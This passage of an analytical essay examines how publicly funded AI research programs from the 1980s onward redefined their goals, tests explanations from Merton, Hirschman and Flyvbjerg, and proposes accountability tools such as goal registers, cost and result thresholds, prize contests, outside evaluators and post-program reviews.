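| Genesis Mission | Double scientific productivity in ten years | The same | None so far | Not applicable | Not applicable | Repeated but not yet measured |
| EU gigafactories | Four sites with about 100,000 chips each | Seven sites | More sites, later competition | 2025–2026, the Commission | Yes | Number of sites, at least |

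The first seven programs all ended up with a measure that was easier to meet or further from the original purpose, sometimes alongside the old ones. They differ much more in how openly they changed their measures. Four told their funders, but only Alvey's director plainly reported how the program had done on its main original goal.

### Testing four explanations

Programs may change their criteria because they promised too much to get funding. Roland and Shiman think that government agencies often do this, and that they "promise what they must and obfuscate when they fail". This fits Strategic Computing, since Cooper wanted the military applications in order to persuade Congress. It also fits the Fifth Generation project, whose planners included part of their vision for political reasons, according to one of their allies. The Human Brain Project's director was making sweeping claims while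 the Commission was still choosing a winner.

Overselling does not explain theme 306, because China's leaders approved much more money than a leading scientist had suggested, and the theme promised nothing specific. Alvey's goals were vague rather than extravagant. In South Korea, the companies competing for the money did not choose the 95 percent target. Overselling also cannot explain why some programs hid the change, since Strategic Computing and the Human Brain Project both promised too much, but only one made the change publicly.

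As an explanation, turnover among leaders fits Strategic Computing best. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA had seven directors, one of them acting, and six people ran its successive main computing offices. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted long. Ronald Ohlander, for example, planned to have a single contractor combine the AI components from different laboratories. He left before fully developing the plan, and his successors never pursued it consistently.

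Some programs changed their goals without changing leaders. The Fifth Generation project narrowed its goals while Fuchi led its research from start to finish, and Li Guojie's center gave up on intelligent machines under its first director. In the Human Brain Project, the dispute over goals came first, and Markram lost his powers as a result. Turnover may better explain why some programs stopped reporting on their early promises. A manager who inherits somebody else's promise has little reason to report on it, whereas Fuchi stayed long enough to have to answer for his own. Alvey fits this pattern too, because Oakley, who had run the program, conceded that its sales were weak, while the man who ran its successor preferred another measure. Three cases are too few to prove this explanation.

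The best explanation for the change in theme 306's measures of success is that technology advanced in an unplanned direction, as its experts saw the computer industry settling on common standards. This also explains much of the change in Strategic Computing, which in Roland and Shiman's words "went where the technology allowed it to go", although DARPA's managers contributed by cutting the AI budget. It only partly explains the change in South Korea, where the target was tied to the latest foreign models and so already allowed for their progress.

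This explanation fits the Fifth Generation project poorly. Ordinary microprocessors were catching up with ICOT's special hardware, so ICOT had a good reason to change its design, but it kept building the machines. The explanation also fails for Alvey, whose goal was commercial, and mostly fails for the Human Brain Project, whose critics had doubted from the start that anyone could measure the brain's connections. Their objection did not depend on any later discovery.

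The Fifth Generation and Human Brain projects received generous verdicts partly because people who benefited from them did the evaluating. This does little to explain why the programs changed their measures of success, because both projects had narrowed their goals years before their final evaluations, and Strategic Computing never had a final evaluation. At most, the two projects' managers could have expected lenient treatment when they narrowed the goals.

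Alvey counts against this whole explanation. Oakley was candid about a program he had good reason to praise. Walker, who directed Alvey's successor, was defending a smaller budget for his own program, when his interest, if anything, lay in arguing the opposite.

### Merton and Hirschman on changing goals

People may change a program's goal because they gradually come to treat following a rule as the purpose, rather than as a way to serve one. This differs from both learning from results and hiding from them. The American sociologist Robert Merton called it the displacement of goals in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. His example was Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen American citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had traveled on a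 ship flying the American flag.

Something similar happened to the engineers of DARPA's land vehicle. The demonstrations were supposed to encourage research on machine vision, but the engineers' main task became passing the next one. Alvey's collaboration was a way to make British products competitive until Walker treated it as the result. This can happen without anyone lying, which may be why insiders often sincerely deny that anything has changed. Merton was writing about rules, though, and his account covers only cases in which a means replaces an end. It does not explain South Korea, where the ministry kept the same kind of goal but set it at a lower level.

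The economist Albert Hirschman defended programs that start from a mistaken plan. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) describes a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, that relied on local bamboo for about 85 percent of its raw material. A few years after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered, which it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages across the region and began testing faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the trouble.

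He argued that people underestimate their ability to solve problems, so they turn down difficult tasks they could manage. If they also underestimate the difficulty, the two errors cancel out and they go ahead. Suppose a project will cost $140 million and bring benefits of $180 million, but only because its managers will find clever solutions they cannot yet imagine. Since they can't foresee those solutions, they expect benefits of only $110 million and would refuse if they knew the true cost. But if they wrongly expect a cost of $100 million, they start, get into trouble, find the solutions and end up $40 million ahead.

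In one of Hirschman's cases, a change of goal turned out well. An irrigation project in northern Peru had long delays, partly because officials reconsidered what kind of farming it should support. It eventually became a pilot for dividing land into small family farms, with credit and technical help for people who had owned no land.

Hirschman also described a kind of plan that resembles several in the table. Experts who do not know how to solve a problem recommend action on every part of it and call the result a comprehensive program. As the managers learn what works, they drop many of the original objectives. The project may succeed and still leave "a vague sense of failure", because the public remembers the objectives that were dropped. Fuchi could fairly have used this argument about the Fifth Generation project. But Hirschman noticed that such a plan also gives its experts "an excellent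 alibi". Since nobody can carry out all of it, they can blame any failure on the parts that others neglected.

Hirschman called ignorance a crutch, to be used only temporarily. He warned that it makes serious mistakes more likely and thought that countries where invention was already routine needed it less. Invention was already routine in the United States in 1983 and Japan in 1981, so his argument does little to justify overselling their AI programs.

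### Flyvbjerg's evidence and the replies

Bent Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. He reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their estimates by more than costs do. On average, costs were 39 percent above estimates and benefits 10 percent below. Dams had the worst cost overruns, at almost twice the estimate. In four projects out of five, unexpected benefits did not make up for the extra cost. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this more common pattern in *The principle of the malevolent hiding hand*.

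Hirschman also expected people to learn from their surprises and judge later projects better. Flyvbjerg found no clear trend in cost overruns among 1,271 projects opened between 1927 and 2011. In a smaller group of 327 projects, overruns fell by about half a percent a year, which is very slow learning.

These figures are strong evidence against counting on a rescue, but they have limits. Costs and benefits can be compared within a project only for the 327 projects that had figures for both. Flyvbjerg also measured benefits mainly by use in the first year, such as the number of train passengers. And a project can fail his test but still be worth building. If planners expect to spend $100 million for benefits of $200 million, and the average errors apply, they will spend $139 million for benefits of $180 million and still come out ahead.

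Several economists and project researchers defended Hirschman. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, blamed Flyvbjerg's method rather than Hirschman's principle. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that Flyvbjerg had ignored projects' lifetime costs and benefits and their unintended effects. Ika found that Hirschman's pattern was the more common one in a sample of 161 projects financed by the World Bank.

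In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins compared the economic value of 43 dams before and after construction. Hirschman's pattern appeared in 33 percent of them and the harmful pattern in 21 percent. The gains came to $11.3 billion and the losses to $2.3 billion, although a quarter of the projects failed. Dams did badly in Flyvbjerg's data, so the type of project cannot explain the whole disagreement. The choice of measure and the World Bank's selection of projects probably also matter.

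Neither side tested research programs, and first-year use would be a poor measure of them. A speech recognition project might go a decade without producing anything usable and then support an industry. Flyvbjerg's results therefore give reason to distrust the forecasts behind a program like Strategic Computing, but they don't show whether the program was worth its cost.

Even if Hirschman was right, his argument does not justify hiding a change of goal. Hirschman argued that ignorance is useful because it persuades people to begin. By the time managers redefine success, the program has begun and they know about the difficulties. Keeping the funder ignorant at that stage only protects the managers from criticism.

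A better defense of redefinition is that valuable goals can emerge during a program. *Lessons for decision-makers* (2013), from University College London's OMEGA Centre, which studies large transport projects, argues that judgments of success should include objectives that emerge over time. *Future of cities mega transport projects*, a paper on the British government's website, similarly argues against judging such projects too narrowly by how they were delivered. The Peruvian farms support this view. However, managers can also call a result an "emerging" objective after they have already achieved it. An evaluator can allow for that by recording when each new objective appeared and scoring it separately from the old ones.

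### Observable signs of learning and evasion

Documents and dates are easier to check than motives. The next table applies five signs of learning to Strategic Computing, where the evidence is clear, and to the Human Brain Project, whose defenders deny that its goal changed.

| Sign of learning | Strategic Computing | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|
| A dated public document gives the reasons for the change | No | Yes, the mediators' report of March 2015 |
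| Managers adopt the new measure before they know how they will score | No, parallel computers were already doing well | Yes, about a year before the platforms opened |
| The funder learns of the change while it can still stop paying | No | Yes |
| The program publishes its final result on the old measure | No | No |
| Later official accounts admit that the goal changed | No | Sometimes |

Strategic Computing shows none of the five signs. High performance computing could still have been a reasonable choice, because Schwartz had a serious technical argument for moving money away from AI. But he made it inside DARPA, and Congress never had the chance to weigh it. The managers may have learned something about the technology while evading scrutiny of the program.

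The Human Brain Project clearly shows three of the signs. The change in its goal mostly reflected learning, though outsiders had to force it. Later descriptions were evasive because they made the new goal sound like the original one.

Some of these signs are easier to fake than others. Anyone can write a good technical reason after the fact, so an explanation from the time of the change is better evidence than a later one. In 1993, for example, the official reason for the Fifth Generation project's cuts differed from the one its managers had given in 1984. A program's willingness to adopt a measure it might still fail is harder to fake.

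The missing final result is weak evidence of evasion by itself. Theme 306 also lacks a final result, although its experts changed course early and with a government official taking part. Publishing the result matters mainly because it lets others judge the change without guessing at anyone's motives.

### The selection problem and Apollo

Most of the programs in the first table were included because their goals changed, so the table cannot show how often state programs redefine success or whether overselling makes that more likely. Suppose a government oversells 80 of its 100 research programs, and 16 of those 80 later change their goals, as do 4 of the other 20. Of the 20 programs that changed their goals, 80 percent were oversold, even though oversold programs were no more likely to change than the rest. The rate was 20 percent in both groups.

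Flyvbjerg made the same criticism of Hirschman, who had studied only 11 projects and privately admitted that he wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes". A better study would list every program above a certain size before looking at what happened to its goals. The small sample here can still disprove a sweeping claim. Fuchi's long tenure, for example, shows that a program can narrow its goals without changing its leader.

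The Apollo program, by comparison, kept its original measure of success. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to support landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. NASA did this in July 1969, after the presidency had changed hands twice and the agency had changed administrators. Turnover therefore does not always lead to a new goal.

Roland and Shiman attribute Apollo's success to components that were already "within reach". Getting the spacecraft's more than seven million parts to work together was an enormous engineering problem. When one part fell behind, NASA could usually fix it with more money and people, but DARPA could not do the same for machine vision.

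The AI programs give this explanation some support. Each tended to keep the parts engineers knew how to build. ICOT delivered a parallel machine without the planned speech and image capabilities, and the Human Brain Project delivered its computing platforms without the simulated brain.

Apollo also had an unmistakable test, which could explain equally well why its goal didn't change. The Manhattan Project had the same two advantages. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that it could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and that everyone involved knew they had succeeded once the first bomb exploded. But a clear test doesn't guarantee that a program will keep its goal. DARPA's land vehicle had a target speed of 60 km/h and South Korea's models had a target of 95 percent, and their sponsors abandoned both targets.

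Whether a goal was "within reach" is much easier to judge afterward, which weakens Roland and Shiman's explanation. When Kennedy proposed the Moon landing, the United States had sent one person into space, for about fifteen minutes. DARPA's planners also thought AI was ready for rapid progress, but much of it was not. A fair test of the explanation would need a list, written before the program was approved, of the parts nobody yet knew how to build.

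## Ways to hold a publicly backed AI program to its criteria

Medical researchers who test a new drug have to write down in advance what will count as success. Weapons programs and prize contests also have rules for comparing results with promises, and governments could adapt some of these rules for AI. Under such rules, DARPA would have found it harder to quietly drop its 1980s work on machine vision, though the work itself would have been no easier.

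### A public register of goals

Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers enter the outcomes they will measure in a public register that dates each entry. This stops them from choosing a flattering outcome afterward. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes that each have a 5 percent chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a success is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The managers of an AI program with 20 possible measures of success have the same advantage if they can choose among them at the end.

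*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked how well this system works. It compared the reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015 with each trial's original plan or register entry. The two did not match in 58 trials, or 87 percent. The trial reports correctly reported 76 percent of the primary outcomes, the ones that mattered most, and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new.

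Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the most prestigious, the New England Journal of Medicine and the Journal of the American Medical Association, published none. Editors at a third journal objected that choosing outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship". But the team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if a trial's authors declared the change, and it declared two late additions to its own study.

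A register's main weakness is that it does little good unless somebody has the job of checking it. The New England Journal of Medicine replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. That would be very little time to spend on a program worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but a busy legislator is unlikely to do it unprompted. The entries also have to agree with one another. For one trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registers and a research plan from the same period.

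A register for AI programs would list each program's original criterion and baseline, then every change, with its date, its reason and who approved it. With such a register, anyone could have found all of Fuchi's cuts to the Fifth Generation project on one page.

### Thresholds that force a report

The United States has a stricter system for its largest weapons programs. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, the Department of Defense must notify Congress when the cost per unit, such as an aircraft or missile, rises too far above the baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* gives the thresholds.

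| | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Critical breach | 25 percent | 50 percent |

Congress added the second column in a law for 2006, because until then the department could avoid a breach by updating the baseline. Suppose a missile's expected cost rises from $100,000 to $114,000. That 14 percent rise is not a breach. If the department makes $114,000 the new baseline and the cost then reaches $130,000, the second rise is also about 14 percent. But the cost is now 30 percent above the original baseline, so the department must notify Congress. An AI program that lowers its target a little every year would also need to be measured against its original target.

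After a critical breach, the secretary of defense must either end the program or certify that it is essential to national security and meets several other conditions. If the program continues, the department must restructure it and approve it again before signing further contracts.

Between 2007 and 2015 the department reported 37 breaches, 24 of them critical. Without the law, Congress would probably have learned about some of these cost increases later or in less detail. The law also threatens programs with termination, but POGO, a group that monitors US government spending, says that a breach rarely leads to cancellation. The reports can also be uninformative. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) found that some gave cost growth as the cause of a breach, even though a breach is by definition cost growth.

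Breaches have become less common, falling from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. The law may be part of the reason, but the department also had tighter budgets and started fewer programs.

A fixed threshold can also raise a false alarm. When the department cut its order for one type of small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the development costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the official cost per unit rose by 17 percent and caused a breach. Action on a real breach can also come late. During the original debate, Senator John Tower compared such reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". Up to 255 days can pass between a manager's first reasonable belief that a critical breach has occurred and the secretary's decision.

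For AI, the biggest gap is that the thresholds apply only to cost. Strategic Computing spent about what it had promised, so a cost threshold would not have revealed that it had given up on machine intelligence. A research program would also need thresholds for its results and dates.

### A prize with a fixed test

DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004 with a different kind of program, a $1 million prize for the fastest vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert course by itself in less than ten hours. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that 15 vehicles set out and the best one covered about 7 miles.

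DARPA's report says that many people considered the race a success because of the interest it created. This criterion was applied after the race, but it did little harm because nobody had won and DARPA kept the prize money. According to DARPA (2014), the agency announced a second race the day after the first. It later doubled the prize.

In October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile course under the same ten-hour limit. Five finished, four of them within the limit. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took 6 hours and 53 minutes and averaged 19.1 miles an hour. All but one of the vehicles went farther than the best of 2004. The courses differed, so the comparison is not exact, but the improvement is far too large for a slightly shorter route to explain.

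The rules of DARPA's 2005 Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles avoided much of what went wrong with the agency's 1980s vehicle, whose engineers tuned their software to one road in Colorado. DARPA revealed the route only two hours before the start and had kept teams out of the surrounding area since July. It also let teams choose their methods, so a team could succeed in a way that DARPA's experts would not have chosen.

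The 2005 Grand Challenge cost DARPA about $7.8 million plus the $2 million prize. The total cost was much higher, because the teams paid for their own vehicles and more than 1,000 people worked on the 43 semifinalist teams. A government can pass on costs like these only if competitors can find sponsors. Volkswagen sponsored Stanford's team, but a university could hardly train a frontier AI model in the hope of winning $2 million.

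A prize also rewards passing the test, even if the test doesn't cover everything the program is meant to achieve. Stanley drove more than four times as far as the robot scout in the 1983 plan was supposed to, but it followed a route that DARPA supplied and did not have to look for military targets. DARPA told Congress that driving safely in all environments, including cities full of people, remained a challenge. In 2007 it held a third contest, the Urban Challenge. A sponsor can use a series of contests to work toward a distant goal, provided it does not present success in the first contest as reaching that goal.

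### Outside evaluators with the right to publish

A prize works only when a single event can show whether a program met its criteria. Most programs need someone to examine them over several years, as Alvey's evaluators did. In late 2026 two private American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them and assess the safety of their AI models. A government could ask for similar terms for the evaluators of a state program.

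Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | What a state funder could require |
|---|---|---|---|
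| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Teams from four organizations | A team that the funder or its auditor chooses and pays |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each team | Everything needed to test the criterion |
| Duration | Promised as ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | From approval to the final evaluation |
| Publication | No company veto, but the company can require redactions | The company can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Scores in full, with an outside referee for disputed redactions |

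The terms of OpenAI's pilot are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had led people to expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that on 12 September Altman had pledged employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. OpenAI described the pilot as a first phase, so it may still widen the access. For now, the pilot is a small example of how the rules for evaluation can also narrow.

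METR's first major report under the Anthropic agreement shows the value and limits of access. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document was worded less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was literally true, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close the figure was to 2.

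METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this only because it had negotiated the right to say when the company removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Every state contract should include such a clause and should not give the agency the kind of veto DARPA obtained over its own historians.

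Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected before the terms came out that METR had no authority that Anthropic could not take away, and that some of its staff had close social ties to AI companies. METR had disclosed these ties. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on the companies for access. Gyges is right that a company can withdraw that access. A government is in a stronger position because it can make the evaluator's access a condition of the next payment.

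Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer, and a funder could use the same method. An evaluator can disprove the claim that "the model reaches 95 percent of the leader's score on these five tests," but "the program has strengthened national capability" is too vague to disprove. Evaluators should also keep a record of changes to their own work. When METR (2026) revised its review of an Anthropic risk report in May, it published both versions with a list of the differences.

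### A review after the program ends

Roland and Shiman end their history of Strategic Computing by suggesting that Congress require a post-mortem whenever it funds a project of that size. Under that rule, someone would have had to record what became of the goal of machine intelligence when the program ended quietly in 1993, though the review could still have been poor.

Britain regularly reviews its research programs. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) covers an £831 million fund that supported 34 programs, several of them in AI. UK Research and Innovation, the state body that ran the fund, hired the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate it in stages from 2020. Starting early let the evaluators collect baselines, and they also compared the fund's results with those of other public research. For example, papers from the fund were cited more than the average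 for the agency's other grants, after adjustment for field.

The evidence about money was much weaker. Technopolis had expected at least 12 programs to finish their own final evaluations in time, but only five did. Four tried to put a monetary value on their benefits. In one case, the figures covered all 44 data collections at a research institute, including those the fund had not paid for. In another, researchers asked people what they would pay for a national digital museum collection that did not yet exist. Technopolis still concluded that the fund had been "good value for money", partly because of its citations and its influence on policy.

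The evaluators were open about these gaps, so a careful reader can give their verdict less weight. They were less careful about targets. In the evaluation, 57 percent of program leaders said they had new or improved ways of assessing research that crossed disciplines. Technopolis noted that the fund had never set a target for this, but still wrote that "one can argue that this is a positive result". Without a target, the evaluators could have said the same about 40 percent.

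Evaluations are difficult to time. Thirteen programs were still running when the evaluators did their fieldwork, and the last will not close until 2029 or 2030. But if the evaluators had waited, many of the people they wanted to interview would have moved on. A sensible law would therefore require two reviews, one at the close to score the program against its original criterion and a shorter one about five years later to look for delayed benefits. It would also bar the agency that ran the program from choosing the reviewers.

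### Risky research, gaming and outdated tests

Programs should report missed targets publicly, but managers should not be punished automatically for them. Scientists may object that fixed criteria discourage risky research, and managers who lose their jobs whenever they miss a target will choose targets they can easily hit. DARPA doubled the prize after every vehicle failed in 2004, because the failure was public and the people in charge still thought the goal was worth pursuing. A program that won its funding by promising a particular result needs a criterion, but governments should also keep funding some exploratory research with no specific goal, as DARPA did before 1983.

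People also learn to game whatever a funder measures, and this objection is harder to answer because no measure is completely safe. Nunn-McCurdy managers can act to avoid reporting a breach, and the land vehicle's engineers used software that assumed the road was flat. Hidden tests help. In 2005 DARPA gave teams the qualifying course in advance but kept the race route secret, so they could practice without memorizing the route. Testing the whole task under realistic conditions also helps, since software that can interpret a random sample of real court hearings is useful even if its makers cared only about the score.

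AI poses a special problem because its tests go out of date very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that requires a model to work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

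A national program approved that April with a target of 50 percent by 2031 would have looked ambitious, but by the end of the year it could have met the target by buying access to someone else's model. The target would then have been useless as a measure of the program, even though nobody had changed it.

The score also depended on the setup. Astra reached 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard setup. A program with a 90 percent target would have passed with the first and failed with the second, so the criterion has to specify the setup as well as the test.

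A funder can plan for a benchmark becoming too easy by writing the replacement rule in advance. For example, the rule could require the evaluator to introduce a harder test once any publicly available model scores 95 percent in the standard setup, and to report results on both tests for a year. The evaluator should choose the new test, because the program's managers will know which tests suit their model. A safer approach still is to use benchmarks only as milestones and base the final criterion on a practical result, such as how well a machine does a particular job compared with the people who do it.

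### A worked example

Return to the invented ministry that wants a machine to interpret speech in court. This time, in 2026, it writes the following terms.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Criterion | By the end of 2032, the machine makes no more serious errors an hour than certified interpreters do on the same 500 one-hour recordings, which the evaluator draws at random from hearings in all courts. |
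| Baseline | Interpreters make 2 serious errors an hour and the best existing machine makes 12. The milestone for 2029 is 4. The budget is €400 million. |
| Evaluator | The national audit office hires a laboratory, which keeps the recordings secret until after each yearly test and publishes every score within 30 days. |
| Rule for changes | The program registers any proposed change with its reason, its latest score on the original criterion and any results it already has on the new one. Parliament votes before the next payment. The evaluator keeps scoring the original criterion to the end. |

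The ministry also has to define a serious error, so it asks three bilingual lawyers to read transcripts without knowing whether a person or a machine interpreted. An error is serious if at least two of them think it could change the meaning of the testimony. The ministry also borrows a threshold from the weapons rules. If a score is more than 20 percent worse than its milestone, the program must report to parliament within 45 days.

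In 2029 the machine averages 5 serious errors an hour, 25 percent worse than the milestone, so the managers have to report. They find that it makes 1.5 errors an hour on the 300 clearest recordings but 10.25 on the other 200, where people interrupt each other or stand too far from the microphone.

The managers could respond by asking the courts to give each speaker a separate microphone, at a cost of €40 million, and asking the evaluator to test on hearings recorded that way. They expect a better score but cannot be sure, since no such recordings exist yet. Parliament agrees because the microphones would improve real hearings as well as the test. The evaluator has to retest the human interpreters because they also hear better with the new equipment.

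By 2032 the machine makes 1.7 errors an hour with the new microphones, compared with 1.8 for the interpreters. On recordings made with the old microphones, it makes 4.2 errors an hour, compared with 2 for the interpreters. The program has met its revised criterion but not the original one. Courts that have not bought the new microphones know not to use the machine.

Suppose the managers instead ask the evaluator to exclude recordings with "inadequate audio quality". Their reason sounds almost the same, but the average would fall from 5 errors to 1.5 even though neither the machine nor the courtroom had improved. They cannot present this as a technical adjustment, because the random choice of hearings is part of the criterion. They must also register both scores, the 1.5 they have already seen and the 5 they want to replace.

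The rule cannot stop parliament from approving the exclusion anyway, perhaps because ministers want a success to announce before an election. But the evaluator would keep testing all 500 recordings, and the ministry would have to explain why a machine supposedly as good as an interpreter failed in two hearings out of five.
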